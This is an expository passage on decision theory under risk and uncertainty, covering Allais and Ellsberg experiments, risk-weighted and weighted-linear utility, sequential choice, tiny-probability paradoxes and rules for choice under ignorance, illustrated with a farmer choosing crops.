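The reconstruction comes from *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, in which Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) re-analysed data from 81 experiments in 29 studies. They call the effect fragile. Some experiments found the reverse pattern, in which people gamble in the first choice and take the smaller, likelier prize in the second. The rows below are from the manuscript by Blavatskyy and colleagues, which covers 83 experiments. John Conlisk ran the experiments in the first two rows, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller those in the next three, and Aurélien Baillon and colleagues the one in the last.

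| Experiment | People | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary millions, simple lotteries | 236 | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Imaginary millions, lotteries in three steps | 212 | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Imaginary millions, general public | 401 | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Real prizes up to $28, general public | 524 | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Real prizes up to $28, students | 74 | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Real prizes up to $23, students | 155 | 3.2% | 56.2% |

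Conlisk's two experiments used the same prizes, but the Allais pattern largely disappeared when he presented the lotteries in stages. Across the collected experiments, describing the options as simple lotteries raised the probability of the pattern by about 13 percentage points. The Allais pattern was also more common when the middle prize was close to the top one, as in Kahneman and Tversky's version. The reverse pattern tended to appear when the gamble moved equal amounts of probability to the top and bottom prizes, whereas Allais's gamble moved ten times as much to the top prize as to the bottom one.

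The size of the prizes also matters, but its effect is hard to separate from the effect of using imaginary money, because hardly any experimenter can pay out millions. The fragility of the Allais pattern doesn't show that expected utility describes people's choices accurately, because the reverse pattern also violates it. In the last row of the table, nearly six people in ten violate expected utility.

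Such choices may not express an attitude to risk at all. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, compared lotteries with riskless "mirrors" of them. The mirror of a 10 per cent chance of $25 pays 10 per cent of $25 for certain, so finding its value of $2.50 takes only arithmetic. Participants nevertheless misvalued the mirrors much as they did the lotteries, as if they were distorting probabilities, although the mirrors involved no risk. Those who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to make larger ones with lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk comes from the difficulty of combining several numbers.

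Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and colleagues (2025) reply in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment* that the design was confusing. They attribute the match between lotteries and mirrors to the three quarters of participants who made mistakes on the comprehension questions. These participants also chose stochastically dominated options five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. Oprea answers that the result still holds on average among those who made no mistakes, and that the critics' use of medians hides a clear skew towards the same errors. It remains uncertain how much of the effect is due to confusion. Oprea's experiments also concern probability weighting and loss aversion in general, so they bear on Allais's problem only if the same distortions produce the answers there.

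For advice, it matters more whether people endorse their answers on reflection. Buchak cites an early experiment by Kenneth MacCrimmon, who asked people to choose and then to judge which of two prepared justifications was more logical. In one version, only 40 per cent chose as Allais predicted, but 80 per cent preferred the justification for doing so. With different wording, 50 per cent preferred it. A later study by Adam Oliver used health outcomes instead of money, and 14 of its 38 participants gave the Allais pattern. Only seven of the 14 explained both choices. Two gave reasons that suggest extra weight on bad outcomes, two seemed to be judging losses against a shifting idea of what they already had, and three mixed the two. So at least some people who choose this way have the reason that the defence attributes to them.

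### Weighting by rank

The simplest way to change the weights is to apply a function to each probability separately, such as squaring it. But this can absurdly give an option a lower value than one it dominates. Barley yields 40 for certain, and the square of 1 is 1, so its value is still 40. Suppose another crop dominates barley, yielding 40 in a dry year, 41 in a normal one and 42 in a wet one. The squared probabilities are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.09, so its value is 3.6 + 6.56 + 3.78, or about 13.9.

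John Quiggin's theory of 1982 avoids this by applying the function to the chance of doing at least so well. To see how, we can rewrite expected utility as a series of steps up from the worst outcome. The mixture gives the farmer 20 whatever happens. With a chance of 0.7 she gets at least 40 more, and with a chance of 0.3 she gets a further 10. Its expected utility is

20 + 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 51,

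which is the figure we had before. Now replace each chance p with r(p), where r is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as p does. If an act's possible utilities, from worst to best, are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, its value is

u₁ + Σ r(chance of at least uᵢ) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs from the second outcome to the last. When r(p) = p, this is expected utility. When r(p) = p², improvements count for less as they become less likely:

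- Barley: 40
- Mixed: 20 + 0.49 × 40 + 0.09 × 10 = 40.5
- Rice: 0 + 0.49 × 55 + 0.09 × 45 = 31

Rice has dropped from first place to last, and the mixture is now barely ahead of barley. We can also read the calculation as a change of weights. For both the mixture and rice, the worst harvest gets a weight of 0.51, the middle one 0.40 and the best 0.09.

These weights depend on how each outcome ranks among a crop's possible outcomes, so they do not show that she has become pessimistic about the weather. Her credence in a wet year is 0.3 throughout, but a wet year has a weight of 0.09 for rice and 0.51 for sorghum, which does worst in wet years.

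The same function produces Allais's answers. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. In the first choice, the sure million is worth 1, more than the alternative gamble, which is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. In the second, a 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, more than an 11% chance of $1 million, which is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121. Someone with the same utilities who maximised expected utility would choose the option with a chance of $5 million both times.

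### A third attitude

Quiggin worked with given probabilities. Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* extends his formula to credences. She offers it as an account of ideally rational choice, as Briggs explains in *Risk and Rationality* (2015), a review of her book. On Buchak's view, what a person should do depends on their credences and utilities, and also on how much the person decides a gain in the better states can make up for a loss in the worse ones. The *risk function* r represents that decision.

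Buchak argues for treating this as a separate attitude because people can have different reasons for the same caution. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two coffee drinkers both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory can represent both preferences only by having the second cup add less utility than the first.

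Explaining all caution by the shape of the utility function also leads to strange results with large sums. Matthew Rabin proved that if an expected utility maximiser would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever her wealth, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. With a risk function, she can refuse the small bet and still accept some large ones.

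If a farmer has such a function, we can no longer measure her utilities with lotteries in the usual way. Suppose she is indifferent between a normal year's mixed harvest and a 0.6 chance of the best harvest in the table. If r(p) = p², the mixed harvest's utility is 0.6² × 100 = 36, rather than 60. Squaring all her lottery answers gives rice a value of 21.1, the mixture 20.9 and barley 16, which is the same order as under expected utility. The earlier scores of 40.5, 40 and 31 therefore apply to a different farmer, who is also cautious about risk but for whom the correct utility is 60. Buchak instead finds utilities from the improvements a person would trade against each other in acts that rank the states in the same order.

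Buchak's axioms therefore restrict the Sure-Thing Principle to acts that rank the states in the same way. In Allais's first choice, the gamble pays less on ticket 1 than on tickets 12 to 100, but in the second choice, the option with the smaller prize pays more on ticket 1 than on those tickets. Because the four options do not all rank the tickets in the same way, the restricted principle does not require the two answers to agree.

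Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg object that money is only a means, so a million dollars is itself a gamble over the lives a person might lead with it. This makes no difference under expected utility, because we can replace a gamble within a gamble by its average. We cannot do so under risk-weighted utility, because the inner gamble's contribution depends on what else could happen. As Buchak reports their results, they replaced the three prizes with bell-shaped distributions centred on 0, 1 and 2. If the spread was 0.2 or more, no function of the form r(p) = pˣ produced the Allais preferences. With a spread of 0.1, exponents between 2.05 and 2.9 did, but a person would then have to be almost certain that the million would improve her life.

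Buchak replies that the distributions should be lopsided, because a million dollars mainly makes the worst lives less likely. With lopsided distributions and a smaller gap in utility between the two prizes, squaring works again for spreads up to 0.17. She adds that people asked about Allais's choices treat the prizes as final. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, find technical and philosophical problems with both replies. Even if Buchak is right about Allais, the farmer has to follow each harvest through to everything the farmer ultimately cares about to use Buchak's rule correctly, whereas with expected utility the farmer can stop at an average.

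### Weights that belong to outcomes

In *Rational risk‐aversion*, Williamson and Bottomley (2024) reject both theories. They object to Buchak's mainly because it violates an axiom called *Betweenness*, which requires that if you are indifferent between two options, you are also indifferent between either of them and a coin toss that decides which you get. Suppose someone with r(p) = p² can have 25 for certain or an even chance of 100 or nothing. Both are worth 25 to her. If a coin decides which she gets, she has a 0.25 chance of 100, a 0.5 chance of 25 and a 0.25 chance of nothing. This is worth 0.5625 × 25 + 0.0625 × 75 = 18.75, so she prefers either option to the coin toss.

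Williamson and Bottomley prefer *weighted-linear utility*, an older theory that Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory*, treats mathematically. Each outcome has a weight w as well as a utility, and the value of an act is

Σ P × w × u ÷ Σ P × w.

A harvest with a weight of 2 counts as if it were twice as probable, and the division makes the shares add up to 1 again. Suppose the farmer gives double weight to the two harvests below 40 and a weight of 1 to the others. The mixture is then worth 57 ÷ 1.3, or about 43.8. Rice is worth 52 ÷ 1.3 = 40, the same as barley. A coin toss between rice and barley is also worth 40, as Betweenness requires. The theory can also produce Allais's answers. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, it does so if "nothing" has a weight of 11 and each prize has a weight of 1.

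Because the weights belong to outcomes, a person can be more cautious about bets for millions than about bets for loose change. Buchak's risk function is the same at all stakes, which seems a real limitation. Betweenness is less decisive, because someone who cares about a guaranteed minimum has a reason to dislike the coin toss, which can turn a certain 25 into nothing. She will find the axiom compelling only if she already thinks that guarantees have no special importance.

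### Keeping to a plan

The most discussed argument against all such theories concerns choices made in stages. Suppose someone facing Allais's first choice learns about her ticket in two steps. She first learns whether it is numbered 12 to 100. If it is, she gets $1 million. If not, she can still choose between $1 million for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million.

Before the draw, she plans to take the million if she reaches that point, because this plan amounts to the sure million. But if she does reach it, the 89 safe tickets have been ruled out. With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the gamble is now worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the million is worth 1, so she gambles.

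Other people with Allais's preferences might take the million when they reached that point. They would then break their plan in the second choice, where tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing. They had planned to try for the larger prize, but if one of the first eleven tickets comes up, they face the same decision as in the first choice. Whichever option a person with these preferences favours at that point, she will depart from one of her two plans, provided that what might have happened on the other tickets no longer affects her choice.

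A trader can exploit this with a money pump. Suppose someone with these preferences owns the first gamble. She pays the trader a small fee to exchange it for the sure million. If one of the first eleven tickets comes up, she pays a second fee to exchange the million for the ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. Whichever ticket is drawn, she ends up with what her original gamble would have paid, less one or two fees.

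This works only on a *naive* chooser, who follows whichever plan looks best at each moment and ignores what she will want later. A *sophisticated* chooser works backwards from the end. She foresees that she will gamble if she gets the chance, so she refuses the first exchange because it would gain her nothing. A *resolute* chooser adopts a plan and carries it out. She can pay for the sure million and then keep it, though this requires an account of how an earlier resolution can bind her.

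Rachael Briggs argues that sophistication still leaves the agent worse off than she needs to be. Briggs's example can be adapted to Allais's first choice. Before choosing, the agent can accept $100 and learn whether her ticket is among the first eleven. She knows that if she accepts, she will gamble if it is, so she will effectively have the first gamble plus $100. She prefers the sure million, so she refuses the offer. Yet she could have accepted it and then taken the million, leaving her $100 richer on every ticket. She can therefore prefer not to have free information, contrary to Good's theorem. She would still want the perfect weather forecast, because her prospects are worth 53.4 with it, compared with 40.5 for the mixture.

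Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that the argument combines two incompatible views of what an agent is. Sophisticated choice makes sense if a person is a series of selves, each of which can influence the later ones but cannot choose for them. In that case, no self ever had the option of accepting the $100 and then taking the million. The earlier and later selves are like two players whose separate choices lead to a result that both dislike, and game theorists do not usually call such players irrational. If the person is instead one agent who lasts through time, the better plan is available to her, but then she should choose resolutely and will carry it out.

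This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. But if nobody is at fault when a series of selves loses money, then neither is the farmer who pays to go round in a circle from barley to rice and back. Those who take Buchak's first view can therefore no longer use the money pump to argue for Transitivity either. The second view requires resolute choice, and its supporters have to explain why it is reasonable to take the million when one would now rather gamble.

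### Redescribing the outcomes

Defenders of expected utility can also accept Allais's answers and deny that the answers violate the rule. Somebody who gambles in the first choice and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million, and may feel regret that she would not feel if she drew the same ticket in the second choice. If "nothing, after giving up a million" is a different outcome from "nothing", it can have a lower utility, and the answers no longer contradict the rule.

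The philosopher John Broome would allow such a distinction only if it can be rational to prefer one of the two outcomes to the other, so the verdict on Allais's answers depends on whether it is reasonable to mind the regret. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects this restriction. If someone irrationally prefers one outcome to another and pays to get it, she is doing what she should given her desires, and her desire is what is irrational. He accepts that any behaviour then fits expected utility. He thinks this is right for a general theory of how goals, beliefs and behaviour are connected, though economists who want to predict demand need something stronger.

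Pettigrew's more systematic version starts from the idea that the value a person assigns to an act should be an estimate of the utility it will produce. Suppose one bet pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays 100 if it lands tails. Each bet is worth 50 by expected utility, but 25 if the probabilities are squared. If we measure error by the square of the distance from the truth, the total error for the two bets is 5,000 in the first case and 6,250 in the second, however the coin lands. Pettigrew proves that whenever an assignment of values departs from expected utility, some other assignment is closer to the truth in every state. Buchak replies that the value of an act is meant to rank it as a means to one's ends, not to predict its result, and that a cautious person cares more about errors concerning bad outcomes than good ones.

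Pettigrew does not conclude that cautious people choose wrongly. His *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) uses Buchak's weights to derive a utility for each pair of an outcome and the act that led to it. In the mixture, the worst harvest has a probability of 0.3 and a weight of 0.51, so we multiply its utility by 0.51 ÷ 0.3 = 1.7. The multipliers for the middle and best harvests are 1 and 0.3. The utilities of 20, 60 and 70 become 34, 60 and 21. Their ordinary expected value is 0.3 × 34 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.3 × 21 = 40.5, the same as under Buchak's rule.

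This reproduces all the preferences that Buchak allows without permitting every possible redescription, and she concedes that it solves a problem she had thought insoluble. Under the new utilities, though, the mixture's best harvest scores 21 and its worst 34. Subtracting 20 from every entry beforehand should make no difference, but the scores then become 15 and 0, which reverses their order. So the new utilities cannot represent which result the decision-maker prefers.

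Pettigrew replies in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* that people care about how an outcome comes about. It can be reasonable to think a prisoner's death is worse if you shoot him yourself than if somebody else does. That is a good reason to let utilities depend on acts, but it doesn't justify this particular formula. We still need the risk function to calculate the multipliers, so a bridge law of Pettigrew's kind has the same three inputs as Buchak's, with two of them combined and called utility.

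### Tiny probabilities and enormous prizes

Multiplying by probability also causes trouble when a very small chance comes with a very large prize. In the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli described in 1713, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the prize is 2ⁿ. The chance of winning 2 is 1/2, of winning 4 is 1/4, and so on, so each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. If the prizes are in dollars, a utility function that flattens out can make the expected utility finite. But if they are in units of utility, someone who maximises expected utility should give up anything of finite utility for a single play.

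The Pasadena game is a worse problem for expected utility. The player wins 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and loses that amount if n is even, so the terms of the sum are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, … In that order they add up to about 0.69, but reordering them can produce any total. Nothing about the game makes one order correct, so it has no expected utility. The Altadena game pays 1 more than the Pasadena game whichever toss ends the game, so it is clearly better, but expected utility cannot rank the two. Mark Colyvan's remedy, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to take the difference between two acts in each state and then average the differences. This makes Altadena better by exactly 1.

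Squaring the chances reduces the value of the St. Petersburg game to 3, but the value is infinite again if the prize on toss n is 4ⁿ. Prizes that grow quickly enough will make the value infinite under any risk function that gives some weight to every chance, however small.

A more drastic remedy, dating back to the Bernoullis, is to treat very small probabilities as zero. If she ignores any toss whose probability is below one in a thousand, only the first nine count, and the game is worth 9. But the rule depends on how finely we divide the states. Any complete day-by-day record of a season's weather is extremely improbable, so a farmer who described the weather that way would have to ignore every possibility. She can avoid this by applying the threshold to her chance of reaching a given level of utility, which amounts to using a risk function that is zero for small chances. But she would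 still see no value in a free ticket with a one-in-two-thousand chance of a fortune. Small risks also accumulate, so someone who ignores a one-in-a-thousand danger every day has a 63 per cent chance of meeting it within a thousand days.

The other common remedy is to put an upper limit on utility, so that no prize can be large enough to make up for a sufficiently small chance. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that any way of avoiding such gambles has a price. Imagine that a person is certain of one good year of life. We offer to multiply the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. This looks like a clear improvement, and so does the same offer made again. After 50,000 exchanges she has an unimaginably long life in prospect but less than one chance in 10²¹ of living it. There are three ways to respond:

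- *Recklessness*: accept every exchange, and give up a sure good for a minute chance of an enormous one.
- *Timidity*: refuse some exchange, and so pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk.
- *Intransitivity*: hold that each exchange is an improvement but that the last prospect is no better than the first.

Unbounded expected utility is reckless, whereas bounded utility and the discounting of small probabilities are timid. Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity tends to require implausibly extreme caution, yet still recommends some long shots. It can also make our choices depend on events in distant parts of space and time that we cannot affect. If there is a limit to how much total value can count, the importance of adding more depends on how much already exists anywhere.

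### Requiring only stochastic dominance

The philosopher Christian Tarsney suggests a weaker bridge law, which only requires us not to choose an option that another stochastically dominates. This rule ranks Altadena above Pasadena without calculating any averages, and it doesn't require anyone to accept a minute chance of a huge prize merely because its expected value is high. But the rule may be too weak. None of the farmer's three crops stochastically dominates another, so if the table contains everything she cares about, the rule lets her sow any of them.

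Tarsney replies that the table never contains everything. Suppose her final utility is the harvest plus the value of everything else in her life, which is uncertain and independent of the crop. Suppose also that this other value has a double-exponential distribution (a sharp peak with fairly thick tails) and typically lies about 600 away from its average. Then rice gives her a better chance than the mixture of reaching any given total. Rice has an expected advantage of only 1, but that is enough because the background uncertainty smooths out the differences in risk between the crops. So she must sow rice after all, as expected utility recommends.

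Long shots are different, as in a choice between a sure gain of 1 and a one-in-a-billion chance of a vast prize. For the same kind of distribution, the gamble can dominate the sure gain only if the background value typically varies by about a billion, no matter how large the prize is. A person with less background uncertainty may decline the gamble, however high its expected utility.

This explains why expected utility might be a good guide to ordinary choices and a bad one when the probabilities are tiny. But the explanation requires the farmer to care about the total. If she evaluates the harvest by itself, all three crops are permissible again. The result also depends on the shape of the background distribution. With thinner tails, such as a normal distribution's, rice would not dominate the mixture, because the mixture's safer harvests would give it a better chance of avoiding totals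 far below the average. Whether she must sow rice would then depend on how uncertain she is about matters that her crop cannot affect, which is much the same feature that Beckstead and Thomas find implausible in timid theories.

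## Choosing without precise probabilities

Even stochastic dominance requires a probability for each kind of weather. Suppose the farmer moves to a valley where nobody has ever farmed or measured the rain. She knows what each crop would yield in a dry, a normal or a wet year, but has no idea how often each kind of year comes. If she added probabilities such as 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to the table, she would be making them up. For cases like this, decision theorists around 1950 proposed several rules that use only the utilities in the table.

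### Four rules for complete ignorance

*Maximin*, which Abraham Wald brought into statistics, is the rule of choosing the act whose worst outcome is best. The farmer used this pessimist's rule to choose barley, whose worst outcome is 40, compared with 20 for the mixture and 0 for rice.

Leonid Hurwicz wanted the best outcome to count as well. In his rule the agent picks a weight α between 0 and 1 to express her optimism, and the value of an act is

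α × (best outcome) + (1 − α) × (worst outcome).

Barley is worth 40 whatever α is, the mixture is worth 20 + 50α, and rice is worth 100α. All three are worth 40 when α is 0.4. The farmer sows barley if α is lower than that and rice if it is higher, so the mixture is never the single best choice. To find her α, she can ask herself what guaranteed harvest would be as good as a crop that yields either 100 or 0, when she has no idea which. If her answer is 40, her α is 0.4.

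Savage proposed *minimax regret* in 1951. The regret of an act in a state is the gap between its utility and the highest utility any available act has in that state. The rule is to choose the act whose largest regret is smallest.

| Regret | Dry | Normal | Wet | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 0 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Mixed | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Rice | 40 | 5 | 0 | 40 |

By this rule she sows the mixture. A much older approach, dating back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives every state the same probability and then maximises expected utility. Barley then scores 40, the mixture 50 and rice 51.7, so she sows rice.

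### What each rule gives up

In *Games Against Nature* (1951), John Milnor studied such rules through the general conditions they satisfy, and he published his full set of axioms in 1954. All four rules rank every pair of acts, ignore how we label the states, and prefer an act that does better in every state. They differ on these conditions:

| Condition | Laplace | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
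|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option never changes how the others rank | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Giving every act the same bonus in one state changes nothing | yes | no | no | yes |
| Splitting a state into two identical ones changes nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Tossing a coin between two equally good acts is no worse than either | yes | yes | no | yes |

Suppose the government pays every farmer an amount worth 40 in a dry year, whatever she has sown. The worst outcomes are now 40 for barley, 60 for the mixture and 40 for rice, so maximin switches from barley to the mixture. The switch looks odd because the payment does not depend on the crop, but a cautious farmer can reasonably reply that she chose barley to protect herself against drought, and the payment now does that for her.

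Under minimax regret, adding an option the farmer would not choose can change her choice among the others. Suppose a seed merchant also offers taro, which yields 115 in a wet year and nothing otherwise. The largest regrets are now 75 for barley, 45 for the mixture, 40 for rice and 60 for taro, so she switches from the mixture to rice. An offer can be relevant when it carries information, as when a merchant who knows the valley stocks only wetland crops, but this merchant knows no more than she does. Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker condition, under which a new option cannot change the ranking of the others if, in each state, some existing option is at least as good. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) uses this condition to characterise the rule. Taro changes the ranking only because it yields more than every other crop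 in a wet year.

Under Hurwicz's rule, a coin toss between two options can be worth less than either option. Suppose one crop yields 100 in dry years and 0 otherwise, and another yields 0 in dry years and 100 otherwise. If α is 0.75, each crop is worth 75. If the farmer tosses a fair coin to choose between them, her expected utility is 50 whatever the weather, so the toss is worth only 50, even though either result leads her to sow a crop she values at 75.

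Critics usually object that Laplace's rule depends on how we divide the states. If she distinguishes early droughts from late ones, there are four kinds of weather, and the mixture scores 42.5, barley 40 and rice 38.75. If she distinguishes three kinds of drought, barley scores highest with 40, against 38 for the mixture and 31 for rice. She can therefore make the rule recommend whichever crop she likes by describing dry weather in more or less detail. The economist Ken Binmore considers this fatal to the rule.

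### How much the splitting condition demands

Rejecting Laplace's rule on these grounds has surprising consequences. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified proof of a theorem by Hurwicz. We can follow the proof using crops as an example.

1. Divide the weather into "dry" and "not dry". A crop that yields 0 in dry years and 100 otherwise is as good as one that yields 100 in dry years and 0 otherwise, since only the labels differ.
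2. Split "not dry" into normal and wet. By the splitting condition, the two crops are still equally good.
3. The second crop now yields 100 in one kind of weather and 0 in two. By relabelling, it is as good as a crop that yields 100 only in wet years.
4. So a crop that yields 0, 100 and 100 is as good as one that yields 0, 0 and 100. Rice yields 0, 55 and 100, which puts it between them, so it must be exactly as good as both.

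Rice's harvest in a normal year therefore makes no difference. In general, only the best and worst outcomes of an act can count. If we add the condition about coin tosses, the best outcome stops mattering too. Suppose two crops are equally good and both yield 0 in a dry year. The first yields 100 in a normal year and 0 in a wet one, while the second yields 0 in a normal year and 100 in a wet one. A coin toss between them is worth 0 in a dry year and 50 in a normal or wet one, and must be no worse than either crop. Lowering the best harvest from 100 to 50 therefore does not make a crop worse. We can repeat the step from 50 to 25, and so on towards 0, until only the worst outcome counts, so Milnor's conditions lead to maximin.

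The argument assumes that the same harvests are possible in every kind of weather. If every possible harvest in a dry year were worse than every possible harvest in a wet one, swapping the labels would make no sense. Puppe and Schlag observe that Milnor's conditions would then also permit a farmer to ignore dry years entirely. They restore the proof for cases where the ranges overlap by adding one axiom. In the crop table, even the best dry-year harvest is no better than the worst wet-year harvest, but adding sorghum, which yields 70 in a dry year and 25 in a wet one, would make the ranges overlap.

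Step 4 has a worse difficulty. A crop that yields 0, 100 and 100 dominates one that yields 0, 0 and 100, so it ought to be strictly better. Gustafsson (2022) proves in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* that no rule can satisfy the splitting condition, rank options transitively and independently of the menu, treat states symmetrically, and always prefer an option that dominates another. Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret all violate the dominance condition. For example, if a plant breeder improved rice from 55 to 60 in normal years, all three would rank the new rice no higher than the old. A variant of maximin that breaks ties by the second-worst outcome would rank the new rice higher, but its rankings depend on how we divide the states, as those of Laplace's rule do.

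Gustafsson concludes that we should give up the splitting condition, so Laplace's rule is no worse off than any plausible rival. Every plausible rule then needs a principle for dividing up states. He considers treating two states as distinct whenever some possible option would have different outcomes in them, but admits that this would probably create a huge number of states. It may be more sensible to doubt that anybody is ever so ignorant. For example, a farmer who can tell that dividing drought into three kinds does not make it three times as likely already knows something about the weather.

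### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which people know some of the probabilities but not others. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball, and bets on its colour pay as follows.

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet 2 | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| Bet 3 | $100 | 0 | $100 |
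| Bet 4 | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. Both times they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is one third for bet 1 and two thirds for bet 4. No credences fit both preferences. If a person prefers betting on red to betting on black, her credence in black must be below one third. Her credence in yellow is then above one third, so she should give bet 3 a better than two-thirds chance of winning and prefer it to bet 4. Adding a risk function doesn't help, because a person with one still never prefers a smaller chance of the same prize. The preferences violate the Sure-Thing Principle, since bets 3 and 4 are bets 1 and 2 with $100 added on yellow.

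In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg argued that these people choose deliberately and follow a rule. They act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than they are on their own best estimates. He called the feature they respond to *ambiguity*.

Across 40 laboratory experiments with Ellsberg's urns, slightly more than half of the participants, on average, avoided the ambiguous bets. Single experiments are often too small to give precise estimates. In one, 18 of 27 participants gave Ellsberg's answers, so the true proportion could have been anywhere from 46 to 83 per cent. The aversion found with the urns also doesn't extend to all bets. In a larger set of experiments, with more than 500 participants, people avoided ambiguity when they had a moderate chance of a gain, but were neutral or sought it out when the chance was small or they could lose money.

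In *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2013) let participants choose which events to bet on, so they had no reason to suspect that the experimenters had stacked the urn against a particular colour. A large majority were neutral about ambiguity, many others chose incoherently, and only a few were averse to it. Suspicion may therefore account for part of the ambiguity aversion that experiments usually find.

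However, experimenters often ask people for several decisions and then pay for one at random, which could hide real aversion to ambiguity. *Randomize at your own Risk* discusses this problem. Suppose a coin decides whether the first or the second of Ellsberg's choices counts. Someone who picks bets 2 and 3 wins on black in one case and on anything but black in the other, so her overall chance is exactly one half, whatever is in the urn. Bets 1 and 4 together also give her one half. A person who dislikes ambiguity and thinks about the whole experiment has no reason to prefer either pair. The experiments can detect her aversion only if she considers each choice separately, as some people do.

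### Sets of probabilities

If no single probability function represents the beliefs of the person at the urn, we can use several. A *credal set* contains all the probability functions that represent an agent's imprecise beliefs. For the urn, it could contain every function that assigns one third to red, anything from 0 to two thirds to black, and the rest to yellow.

Credal sets also show how much evidence a belief is based on. In an example by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman knows that the players in one tennis match are evenly matched but knows nothing about the players in another. If her credence that a given player will win were precise, it would have to be one half in both matches, yet it seems reasonable for her to bet on the first and not the second. With a credal set, we can represent her belief as a probability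 close to one half for the first match and a wide range of probabilities for the second.

Suppose the farmer asks around in the next valley and concludes that the chance of a dry year is between 0.2 and 0.5. She learns that normal years outnumber wet ones by four to three. If the chance of a dry year is d, the expected utilities are 40 for barley, 20d + 64.3 × (1 − d) for the mixture, and 74.3 × (1 − d) for rice.

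| Chance of a dry year | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Mixed | 55.4 | 51 | 42.1 |
| Rice | 59.4 | 52 | 37.1 |

Rice is best when d is below one third, and the mixture is best when d is above it. The simplest way to choose is *maxmin expected utility*, which selects the act whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest. Each act's lowest figure is in the last column, where the mixture's is the highest, so she sows the mixture. In the urn case, bets 1 to 4 have minimum chances of winning of 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so the rule produces Ellsberg's answers.

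Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved a representation theorem for this rule in 1989. They weakened Independence so that it covers only mixtures with a constant, an option equally good in every state, because mixing an ambiguous bet with another ambiguous bet can cancel the ambiguity, whereas mixing it with a constant cannot. For example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a minimum chance of winning of 0, but a coin toss between them wins with a chance of one third whatever is in the urn. Their other distinctive axiom is the condition about coin tosses from Milnor's list. Anyone who satisfies their axioms chooses as if she had a credal set and maximised the minimum expected utility over it.

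The theorem derives the set of probabilities from her preferences, so a very cautious person would appear to have a larger set than a less cautious person with the same evidence. We can't tell from maxmin choices alone how much of her caution comes from a lack of information and how much from her attitude to uncertainty.

Maxmin also seems too pessimistic. Its followers would pay nothing for a bet on black. If the urn contained one red ball and 89 of unknown colour, they would still rather bet on red than on black. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion*, measured ambiguity aversion by varying the chance of red until participants were indifferent between bets with known and unknown chances. Laplace's rule predicted their choices much better than maximin or Hurwicz's rule did, and ambiguity aversion was only a secondary influence.

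There are two simple ways to soften the rule. One applies Hurwicz's idea to expected utilities, giving weight α to the highest and 1 − α to the lowest. The farmer then switches from the mixture to rice when α passes 5/9. The other, which Ellsberg favoured, averages the lowest expected utility with the one based on her best estimate, giving the latter more weight the more confident she is in that estimate. If her best estimate is still 0.3 for a dry year, she sows rice only if the estimate gets more than five sixths of the weight. This fits Ellsberg's description of people who act as if bad outcomes were only somewhat more likely.

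Schmeidler also had a theory that uses no set of probabilities, only weights that need not add up. It values an act step by step from its worst outcome, as Quiggin's formula does. Suppose red has a weight of 1/3, black and yellow 1/9 each, "black or yellow" 2/3, and "red or yellow" 4/9. Then bets on red, black, "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" are worth 1/3, 1/9, 4/9 and 2/3 of the prize, which again gives Ellsberg's answers.

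### Rules that permit more than one act

All these rules produce a complete ranking, but Isaac Levi thought that imprecise beliefs often do not support one. An act is *E-admissible* if it has the highest expected utility under at least one function in the credal set, and on his view only such acts are permissible. Rice and the mixture are E-admissible for the farmer, but barley is not, because the mixture has higher expected utility than barley throughout the range. Her vague information therefore rules out barley, which maximin recommended when she had no information.

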